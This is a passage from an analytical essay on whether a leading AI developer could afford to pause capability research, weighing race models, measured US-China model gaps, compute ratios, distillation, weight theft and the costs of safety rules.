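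A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. Still, a company that shows moderate restraint by cutting the share of compute it uses for capability research from 50% to 25% delays its arrival by only about four months, because its total compute keeps growing.

These numbers are only illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by Kokotajlo's team, and Gan chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that the companies would race at the assumed pace. The model can't reproduce that pace if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. It also assumes the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts. The model is stronger evidence for a shared rule over restraint by one company than for any particular length of pause.

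### When a lead provokes an attack

Unlike a firm in a patent race, a government that is losing can stop the leader by force. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a state tries to acquire new weapons while a stronger one watches. How soon the weapons would be ready predicted preventive war better than whether the programme existed. By that reasoning, the front-runner is in most danger of attack when it is about to finish. A pause that its rival could verify would delay the finish and make an attack less urgent.

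Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. If both are true, the trailing government should see the leader's approaching victory as a threat to its survival, so a race makes war between great powers more likely. They also expect a race to increase the risk of losing control of AI and to undermine liberal democracy.

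They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather stop racing as long as it could be sure that the other would stop too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. An agreement to stop therefore depends more on convincing each side that the other will stop than on punishment.

The type of dilemma depends on how dangerous each side thinks racing would be. In the precipice example with e = 0.5, the trailing team could undercut a fully careful leader and still have an 80% chance of success. It would take that gamble, so mutual trust wouldn't be enough to keep it careful. A government that expected to lose control of its AI if it raced would not take the gamble.

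Someone can also reject the assumption that a lead would be decisive, but that weakens the case for racing as much as it weakens the warning about war. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most persuasive against people who hold both assumptions, as most supporters of a race do.

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of attack to create stability, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the idea that the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. If the threat worked, a small lead would matter much less. The leader could pause because a rival that tried to overtake it would risk losing its data centres.

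There are several reasons to doubt that it would work as smoothly as that:

- Each side has to notice a dangerous project in time. A takeoff lasting a few months inside one company's data centres might leave little warning, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects racing to encourage secrecy.
- Sabotage has to do enough damage. The cyberattacks in *AI 2027* slow DeepCent without stopping it.
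- The victim has to accept the damage without escalating. A missile strike on a data centre is an attack on a country's territory, and the victim may have nuclear weapons.

A nuclear threat deters an act that is easy to recognise. Under this scheme, the forbidden act would be getting too far ahead in research, and the two governments might disagree about when that had happened. The false alarm over Soviet missiles led to a wasteful build-up, but a similar mistake here could lead to an attack on a country that was not about to win.

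### Copying and repeated choices

Most of these models assume that one developer's progress doesn't help its rivals. The precipice model fixes each team's capability from the start. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both players learn how to make AI safe at the same fixed rate, so neither can get ahead by investing more in safety. In reality, followers copy a leader's methods and train on its outputs, and safety results also spread.

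Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, studied copying in ordinary markets. They found that when innovating and imitating cost different amounts, two firms may either race to be first or each wait for the other to move. Such waiting could slow AI development if copying were cheap and being first brought little reward, but few people at the frontier seem to think those conditions hold.

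In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication removes the race. Every company works from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and only in part, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals. A leader could instead trade its knowledge for a laggard's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being first are high, the deal depends on the size of the gap between them.

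If Kokotajlo is right that developers will need several halts, a leader that uses its two-month lead on the first repair has none left for the second unless it gains ground in between. But repeated halts also let rivals see whether the leader keeps its promises and respond in kind. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for such responses, but in its model safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so they never learn from a pause that the problem is harder than they thought.

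Copying can also restore the patent result, in which the leader slows down safely, because a follower that only copies can't overtake the leader. A follower that steals the leader's weights and also has strong researchers is much more dangerous, because it is level with the leader when the pause begins and can keep advancing.

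## Measured gaps between American and Chinese models

In game-theory models, the size of a lead is given, but real developers have to estimate it. In 2026, estimates of America's lead over China ranged from about six weeks to nine months. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure the lead. For one Chinese model, test results published within weeks of each other supported estimates of both two months and eight months.

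### Turning test scores into months

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems such as maths questions or programming tasks. A benchmark stays useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

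The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day as the number of months since an American model first scored higher than the best Chinese model available that day. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when it raised the best American score from about 150 to 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears.

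Between 2023 and December 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, because no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024.

In a separate calculation for 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this does not mean their gap fell from seven months to four, because the newer calculation counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the gap to six months. The gap for open models had grown slightly from an earlier estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

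The average difference in scores over those five months was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same set of scores can therefore support estimates of the gap ranging from four months to more than eight.

### Two months or eight

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

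The difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report. The American testers committed to theirs before seeing any results, and included two whose problems are not public. On some tests DeepSeek's model was almost level with GPT-5.5, the best American model they tested, and on others it was far behind:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (high-school maths contest) | 96% | 96% |
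| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | about 32% |

Developers can prepare for public tests, which probably explains part of the pattern. But the hacking challenges are also public, and they show the widest gap, so difficulty matters too. On easy tests, two models that both get almost everything right will have similar scores even if one is more capable.

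The next Chinese front-runner, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did a little better when it was released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the private PortBench test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

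### Why 6% can be six months

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

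These percentages are compatible with a gap of many months, because the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in scores on an easy test. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, and every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If the task is so easy that DeepSeek's model solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6% of the time, a difference of fewer than five points.

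Converting a score gap into months also requires a rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. A gap of eight points is about 5% of the leading score, but at that rate it is about seven months of progress.

The 5% figure means little because an ability scale of this kind has no natural zero. The formula for p depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave all its predictions unchanged but shrink the percentage gap to less than 1%. A falling percentage may show that China is catching up, or only that both countries' models are getting close to answering every question correctly.

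### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model yet, and for a few weeks many people thought the American lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", as saying that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. He was less sure in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, where he told Chow (2026), "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

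The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares Kimi K3's position on two indexes. Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which had come out 37 and 49 days earlier, so the gap was about a month and a half. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, putting it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

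More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability. The preliminary ECI score had a wide margin of error and relied partly on Moonshot's own results, but other evidence also points to a gap of several months:

- On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 got about 39% right, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models got close to 90%, The Decoder reported.
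- British and American government testers asked models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
- In the same assessment, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts.

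Kimi K3 was therefore close to the frontier in some kinds of programming and well behind it in mathematics and hacking. Its performance may not have been a surprise, since its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, as thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*.

But its strengths matter more for this argument than an average suggests, because they include skills used in AI research. scaling01 found Kimi K3 as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which saves researchers time and money on experiments. In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, ranked second to Fable 5 on an outside test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA. A country could be six months behind in general but much closer in the skills that speed up research.

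### Looking backwards and forwards

All the gaps in months so far measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The rule for pausing depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal if the follower moves along the leader's path as fast as the leader did, and the forward-looking gap is longer if the follower moves more slowly.

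scaling01 estimated this too, using Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 but kept from the public. Its estimated ECI score was 161. If the Chinese trend continued, a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic disclosed it, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trends were steeper and gave a little under nine months each.

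On those figures, Anthropic could have stopped in April 2026 and stayed ahead of China until early 2027. But the trend lines come from a period when American companies kept improving their models and Chinese companies kept learning from them. Neither kind of gap directly shows how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that this is the number worth knowing.

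### Estimates since the summer

Most later estimates put the gap at several months again. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) described Chinese models as potentially only three to six months behind. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 12 November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Two weeks later, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, due partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

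| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek's results, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests CAISI chose | About 8 months |
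| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; 4 in hacking |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Leading companies in each country | 6–9 months |

The November figures are the most recent, but others are better supported. Wang gives no calculation, and Ahmed's nine months is a warning about how far behind Chinese models may end up. The figures do fit an earlier forecast from Epoch AI. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) says the gap seems unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, mainly because Chinese companies have far less compute. It also quotes Z.ai's Tang Jie, who suspected that the gap was "actually widening".

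Four to nine months is a reasonable summary of the gap in general ability between American and Chinese models in 2026. The estimates under four months come from tests the developer chose or from an index weighted towards a few skills.

### What public tests leave out

Training a model to do well on particular benchmarks raises its scores by more than its general ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed ones, plausibly for this reason, so the gap may be larger than its figure. American companies also tune their models for benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning as standard across the industry, with many companies buying training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Z.ai has slightly more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to care about public rankings, because those rankings directly affect its share price.

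But tuning can't explain everything. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work that uses thousands of complex files.

Two models with equal scores may contribute quite different amounts to research, because a company can run more copies of the cheaper one on the same chips. Chinese models have a reputation for being cheap, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found it more expensive to run than Opus 4.8 on the private office test, where it took nearly an hour per task. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs many more words to finish a task.

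The most serious omission is what companies use internally. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months later. Every company uses its models before releasing them, so what matters is the difference in delay:

internal lead = public lead + American delay − Chinese delay.

If American companies hold back their models for three months and Chinese companies for one, a public lead of five months means an internal lead of seven. scaling01 thought that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month, and suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back their next generation of models. Chinese delays are harder to observe, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the internal lead with much confidence. The internal lead would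 matter most in an intelligence explosion, because companies would use their internal models to build the next ones.

### The two-month lead and the nearest rival

A lag of four to nine months is longer than DeepCent's two-month lag in *AI 2027*, but close to the six months the scenario gives for mid-2026, before the theft of Agent-2.

The scenario has been less accurate about competition within the United States. It puts OpenBrain's American competitors about six months behind in July 2027. In the scores that Epoch AI published for models released by late May 2026, they were much closer than that:

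| Company | Model | ECI score | Months behind at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

Each score could be wrong by several points, so the order of the American companies is uncertain. That order also changes quickly. Google took the top score from OpenAI on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI took it back on 5 March. If models that the public couldn't use are included, Anthropic was probably ahead of both in April, because the estimated score for its Mythos Preview model is higher than any in the table.

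scaling01 found that OpenAI and Anthropic were on practically the same path on the Artificial Analysis index in July. Google had fallen behind the best Chinese models on that index, so American companies don't necessarily lead their Chinese competitors.

These measurements support Harms's objection to the scenario's single front-runner. For a company pausing alone, L is usually its lead over another American company, which in 2026 was two or three months at best. If it paused for a four-month repair, it would lose first place, even though the repair would fit within most estimates of the lead over China.

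## What a pause would cost the leader

A four-month repair would erase a company's two- or three-month lead only if each month of pause loses about a month of lead (premise 3). A rival that has fewer chips or relies on copying may need much more than a month to match a month of the leader's progress. Opponents of slowing down usually assume that the leader would lose a lot of ground, and Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) has that view in its title.

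### Counting the loss

Let G be the gap in leader-months, meaning the time the leader took to get from the follower's present level to its own. The leader pauses for P months. The follower moves at rate r, which is its speed as a fraction of the leader's over the same ground. After the pause, the leader has

G − rP

months left. The rate r does the same job as c in the first section, and premise 3 amounts to saying that r is 1.

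Suppose the gap is seven months and the pause lasts three. If r is 1, the gap shrinks to four months, and the leader never recovers the three it lost. If the leader's research normally runs 1.9 times as fast as the follower's, r is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and the gap shrinks to 5.4 months. When both sides return to their old speeds, the gap then grows by 0.47 months each month, so the leader recovers the lost 1.6 months in about 3.3 months.

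| Lead before the pause | Follower's rate r | Lead after a 3-month pause | Longest pause before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 0.53 | 5.4 months | 13.3 months |
| 2 months | 1 | 1 month behind | 2 months |
| 2 months | 0.53 | 0.4 months | 3.8 months |

With a seven-month lead, the leader stays in first place after the pause at either rate. With a two-month lead, it either loses first place or keeps it by less than two weeks, so it would need to know r quite accurately before pausing. Some estimates of real leads are close to this range. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

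### Nine times the compute

The figure of 1.9 comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for Forethought. Parrack assumes pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and examines how it would affect American national security. One form of pacing, a cap on the compute that companies use for research, would still let them deploy AI.

Parrack concludes that the United States can withstand a pause because its main advantage is in compute, where it leads by several years, rather than in research, where it leads by only a few months. America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, additional compute increasingly speeds it up, since a company can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. The speedup is less than proportional to the added compute because some research has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates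 that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

Those two numbers imply that research speed rises with compute to the power of about 0.51, close to a square root. If so, the first cuts in research compute slow research relatively little. A company that halves its research compute keeps 70% of its speed, and one that cuts it to a quarter keeps 49%. The American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as China does, which would take 57% of the laboratory's compute. Its lead would then still grow, at about half the previous rate, and the other 43% would be free for safety and security.

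The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how quickly a much stricter plan would use up a lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring American companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, and the team assumes that the safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. A company that now spends half its compute on capability research would therefore have the equivalent of a fifth as much compute for it. It would keep about 44% of its speed, though nobody has tested whether the exponent still holds after such a large cut. Against a rival with r at 0.53, it would lose a month of lead in roughly a year, whereas with a full stop it would lose a month of lead in less than two months.

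Parrack's second argument doesn't depend on research speed. If American and Chinese models were equally good, America could still run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or in the armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else, or 15 times as much if three American companies each matched it. This is a reason to doubt that losing a few months in research would mean losing everything.

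Parrack's summary of the analysis, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), credits the point about compute partly to Lennart Heim. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim compared compute to factories. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products, sell them everywhere or experiment much. China can therefore train competitive models with far less total compute.

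Estimates of the national ratio vary quite a lot:

- The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American share of advanced AI chips at 75% in 2024 and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1.
- RAND gave shares of 77% and 12%, which make 6.4 to 1, although the text rounds the advantage up to about tenfold.
- In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that America had roughly seven times China's compute.

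If the ratio is really 5 to 1 and a company's advantage shrinks in proportion, the leading American laboratory has about 1.9 times its rival's compute and works 1.4 times as fast. Then r is 0.71, and a three-month pause shortens the lead by 2.1 months instead of 1.6.

### Why the gap has stayed the same

An r of 0.53 fits poorly with the record of the past few years. A follower that slow would have fallen another 17 months behind between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's measurements show no such widening, and the gap was longest near the beginning of the period. So the best Chinese companies moved about as fast as American companies that were working at full speed.

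One explanation is that the Chinese companies made up the difference by copying, in which case they would slow down once they had less to copy. Another is that compute mainly determines how good a model a company can train, and has less effect on how quickly the company improves. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap stayed much the same because the compute gap did. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the follower reaches any given amount of compute, and the corresponding capability, a fixed number of months after the leader. In that case r is 1 even if the follower never copies anything.

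Under the second explanation, the leader would lose more of its lead during a pause, a full month for each month paused, but it could recover more of it afterwards. It would still have its chips and could keep adding to them during the pause, so after restarting it could train as large a model as its compute allowed. That might restore most of the lead within the few months a training run takes, though the leader would still lack the results of the experiments it hadn't run.

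Either way, the leader does better than premise 3 implies, as long as the pause ends before a rival reaches a point where the leader can't catch up, even with a quick recovery.

### What a follower copies

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models to speed up Chinese work. They think distillation deserves the most attention, since it may matter a great deal and companies could do something about it.

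Kokotajlo goes further, telling Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. His team, the AI Futures Project, estimates that America's lead is 4–8 months but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Dividing the lead by that year gives an r between 0.33 and 0.67. The figure implied by Parrack's analysis is near the middle of this range. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are informed guesses. *America First* makes a similar argument about open models from other countries and admits that it is speculation.

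The best evidence on copying is in Epoch AI's analysis of whether laboratories with a tenth of the frontier's compute can keep up. It looks at two ways of copying:

- Reproducing methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a company that knows exactly what to do still has to train a model, which might take three months.
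- Distillation. It can probably save a company several-fold in compute across a broad range of skills, and much more on a narrow one. Copying the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model took only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) of its output, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

A several-fold saving from distillation would roughly offset the 3.5-fold disadvantage that Parrack attributes to a Chinese laboratory. That would explain how Chinese companies kept pace, and it would mean that they lose much of their speed without new American models to learn from. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap, partly because models usually need a lot of their own trial and error to learn to reason. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they simply copied.

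But a fast follower doesn't slow down as soon as the leader stops, because it can still copy the work that put the leader ahead. Suppose that at a gap of seven months, a follower's own work gives it 0.53 of the leader's speed and copying supplies the other 0.47, and that the contribution from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. The table compares this follower with three simpler ones.

| Follower | Lead after 3 months | Lead after 6 months | Draws level after |
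|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up full speed (r = 1) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 7 months |
| Half copying, half own work (r falls from 1 to 0.53) | 4.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 months |
| Only copies (r falls from 1 to 0) | 4.6 | 3.0 | Never |
| Never copies (r = 0.53) | 5.4 | 3.8 | 13.3 months |

A three-month pause still shortens the leader's lead by 2.4–2.7 months against either of the followers that copy, compared with 1.6 months against the one that never copies. The leader loses less later, when the follower has little left to copy. Against the mixed follower, the leader also regains its lead slowly after the pause, recovering half the loss in about ten months, because its new models give the follower something to copy again. The claim in the AI2040 notes that slowing down early is "basically free" therefore fits a pure copier only in the sense that the copier can't overtake the leader, though it does narrow the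 gap.

American companies could speed this up by making copying harder. 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, writes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that they are now trying to limit how far their capabilities spread, which forces followers to rely more on their own compute, data and training methods. 祁 points out that the best Chinese model has dropped to 12th on Artificial Analysis's index. That is weak evidence that the limits are working, because Artificial Analysis had just made its tests harder and the same model ranked fourth on the old version.

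### Stolen weights

Theft is much quicker than distillation. A rival that steals the weights of the leader's best model closes nearly the whole gap at once, whatever the value of r. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft is possible, and notes that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a government and would probably need help to do so.

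Slowing down could therefore protect a lead if companies used the time to improve security. Suppose a company seven months ahead has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen, which would reduce its lead to zero. Its expected lead is 3.5 months. If a three-month pause for security work cut the chance of theft to 20%, the expected lead would rise to 4.3 months with r at 0.53, but fall to 3.2 months with r at 1. These probabilities are invented, and three months may not be enough to stop a determined intelligence service.

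The AI Futures Project makes the same argument about superhuman AI. If American companies race to build it with poor security, China may have the same capabilities almost immediately. Going slower to improve security could give America a larger lead when it matters most. But a company that doesn't fix its security during a pause gets no such benefit, and spies have longer to steal a model that is still the best in the world.

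### What safety rules cost

Most safety rules don't require companies to pause development. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of recent American bills, which mainly require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. From this he estimates that testing would cost a large company $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25–75 billion he allows for training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff and delays would bring the total to about 1% of the training cost. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and tracking where chips are.

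A tenfold compute advantage would then become a 9.8-fold one. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so on the same scale the lead would shrink by three to six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would shorten the lead by one or two months.

Selling advanced chips to China would shorten America's lead by far more. Alexander cites an IFP projection in which unrestricted sales cut America's advantage in new compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. He equates a drop from tenfold to twofold with losing 8–17 months. He finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support these sales.

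But his estimate covers only modest rules, and fixing a misaligned model may cost much more than 1–2%. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that developers probably have to pay "safety taxes", just as a safe car costs more than one without seat belts or airbags. If a safer way of training a model needs more compute, the training run takes longer as well as costing more. He doubts anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. By comparison, the equipment for checking compliance with an international agreement is cheap, at perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

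A company that doesn't slow down can also lose time. Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might be no slower overall. That is possible, but OpenAI is only one company, and nobody knows how many of these setbacks it would have avoided by going more slowly. Still, the argument shows that a company that slows down should be compared with one that races and sometimes has to stop anyway.

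### How China could speed up

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't, since the ninefold advantage is in total national compute and a race is between individual projects. In the forecast behind AI 2027, China puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project, and the leading American company has 15–20%. That company has only 1.5–2 times its rival's compute, so by the square-root rule it works about 1.2–1.4 times as fast. A three-month pause would shorten its lead by 2.1–2.4 months.

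The race scenario assumes that China wants to race. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry, medicine and government instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence. If that continued, r could stay low for a long time. But an American pause or a frightening American model might change their minds.

China's own chips are unlikely to change r much within the next year or two. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforced its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. RAND estimated that it might take 300,000 of China's best chips to match 100,000 of a leading American chip. Chinese chip production is therefore a small worry during a three-month pause but a large one during a pause of several years.

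Weak export controls are a more immediate problem. RAND describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, in breach of American rules. Those dies gave China as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100s, while estimates of ordinary smuggling at the time were in the tens of thousands of chips. Smuggling has since become a bigger concern. In the projections that Astral Codex Ten cites, America adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles, but only ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate.

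If controls failed completely, America's national compute advantage would fall from tenfold to twofold. If an American company's advantage shrank by the same factor, the leading Chinese laboratory would have more compute than its American counterpart. That would make r about 1.2, and the leader would lose more by pausing than premise 3 implies.

America might also lose its lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls that lead fragile because power grids, slow permits and political opposition increasingly hold back American data centres while China mobilises to catch up.

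A discovery could help China too. Epoch AI points out that having few chips encourages a company to try risky ideas that would save compute. DeepSeek's R1 used an estimated tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan describes Chinese work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power and memory. American laboratories also work on quantization, and they can copy Chinese methods, especially from models whose weights are public. Epoch AI finds that the companies with the most compute have made many of the most notable discoveries, so a Chinese breakthrough that America couldn't quickly match is possible but not the most likely outcome.

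The AI Futures Project is perhaps too dismissive of Chinese talent. It reasons that a thousandfold increase in top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold if compute stayed fixed, so a two- to fourfold advantage in human talent would make little difference. But if the returns diminish at a constant rate, by those figures a fourfold advantage would be worth about a 1.9-fold increase in speed, as much as Parrack's compute advantage. The team doubts that China has such an advantage, and its importance would fade once AIs did most of the research. The advantage could still matter for a pause that began before then.

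### Revenue, staff and restarting

A company can keep selling its existing models during a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a temporary stop by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. That would keep revenue coming in and might even help profits at first, since, according to Epoch AI, research costs are the main reason AI companies lose money. Continued sales would also leave those models available for rivals to distil.

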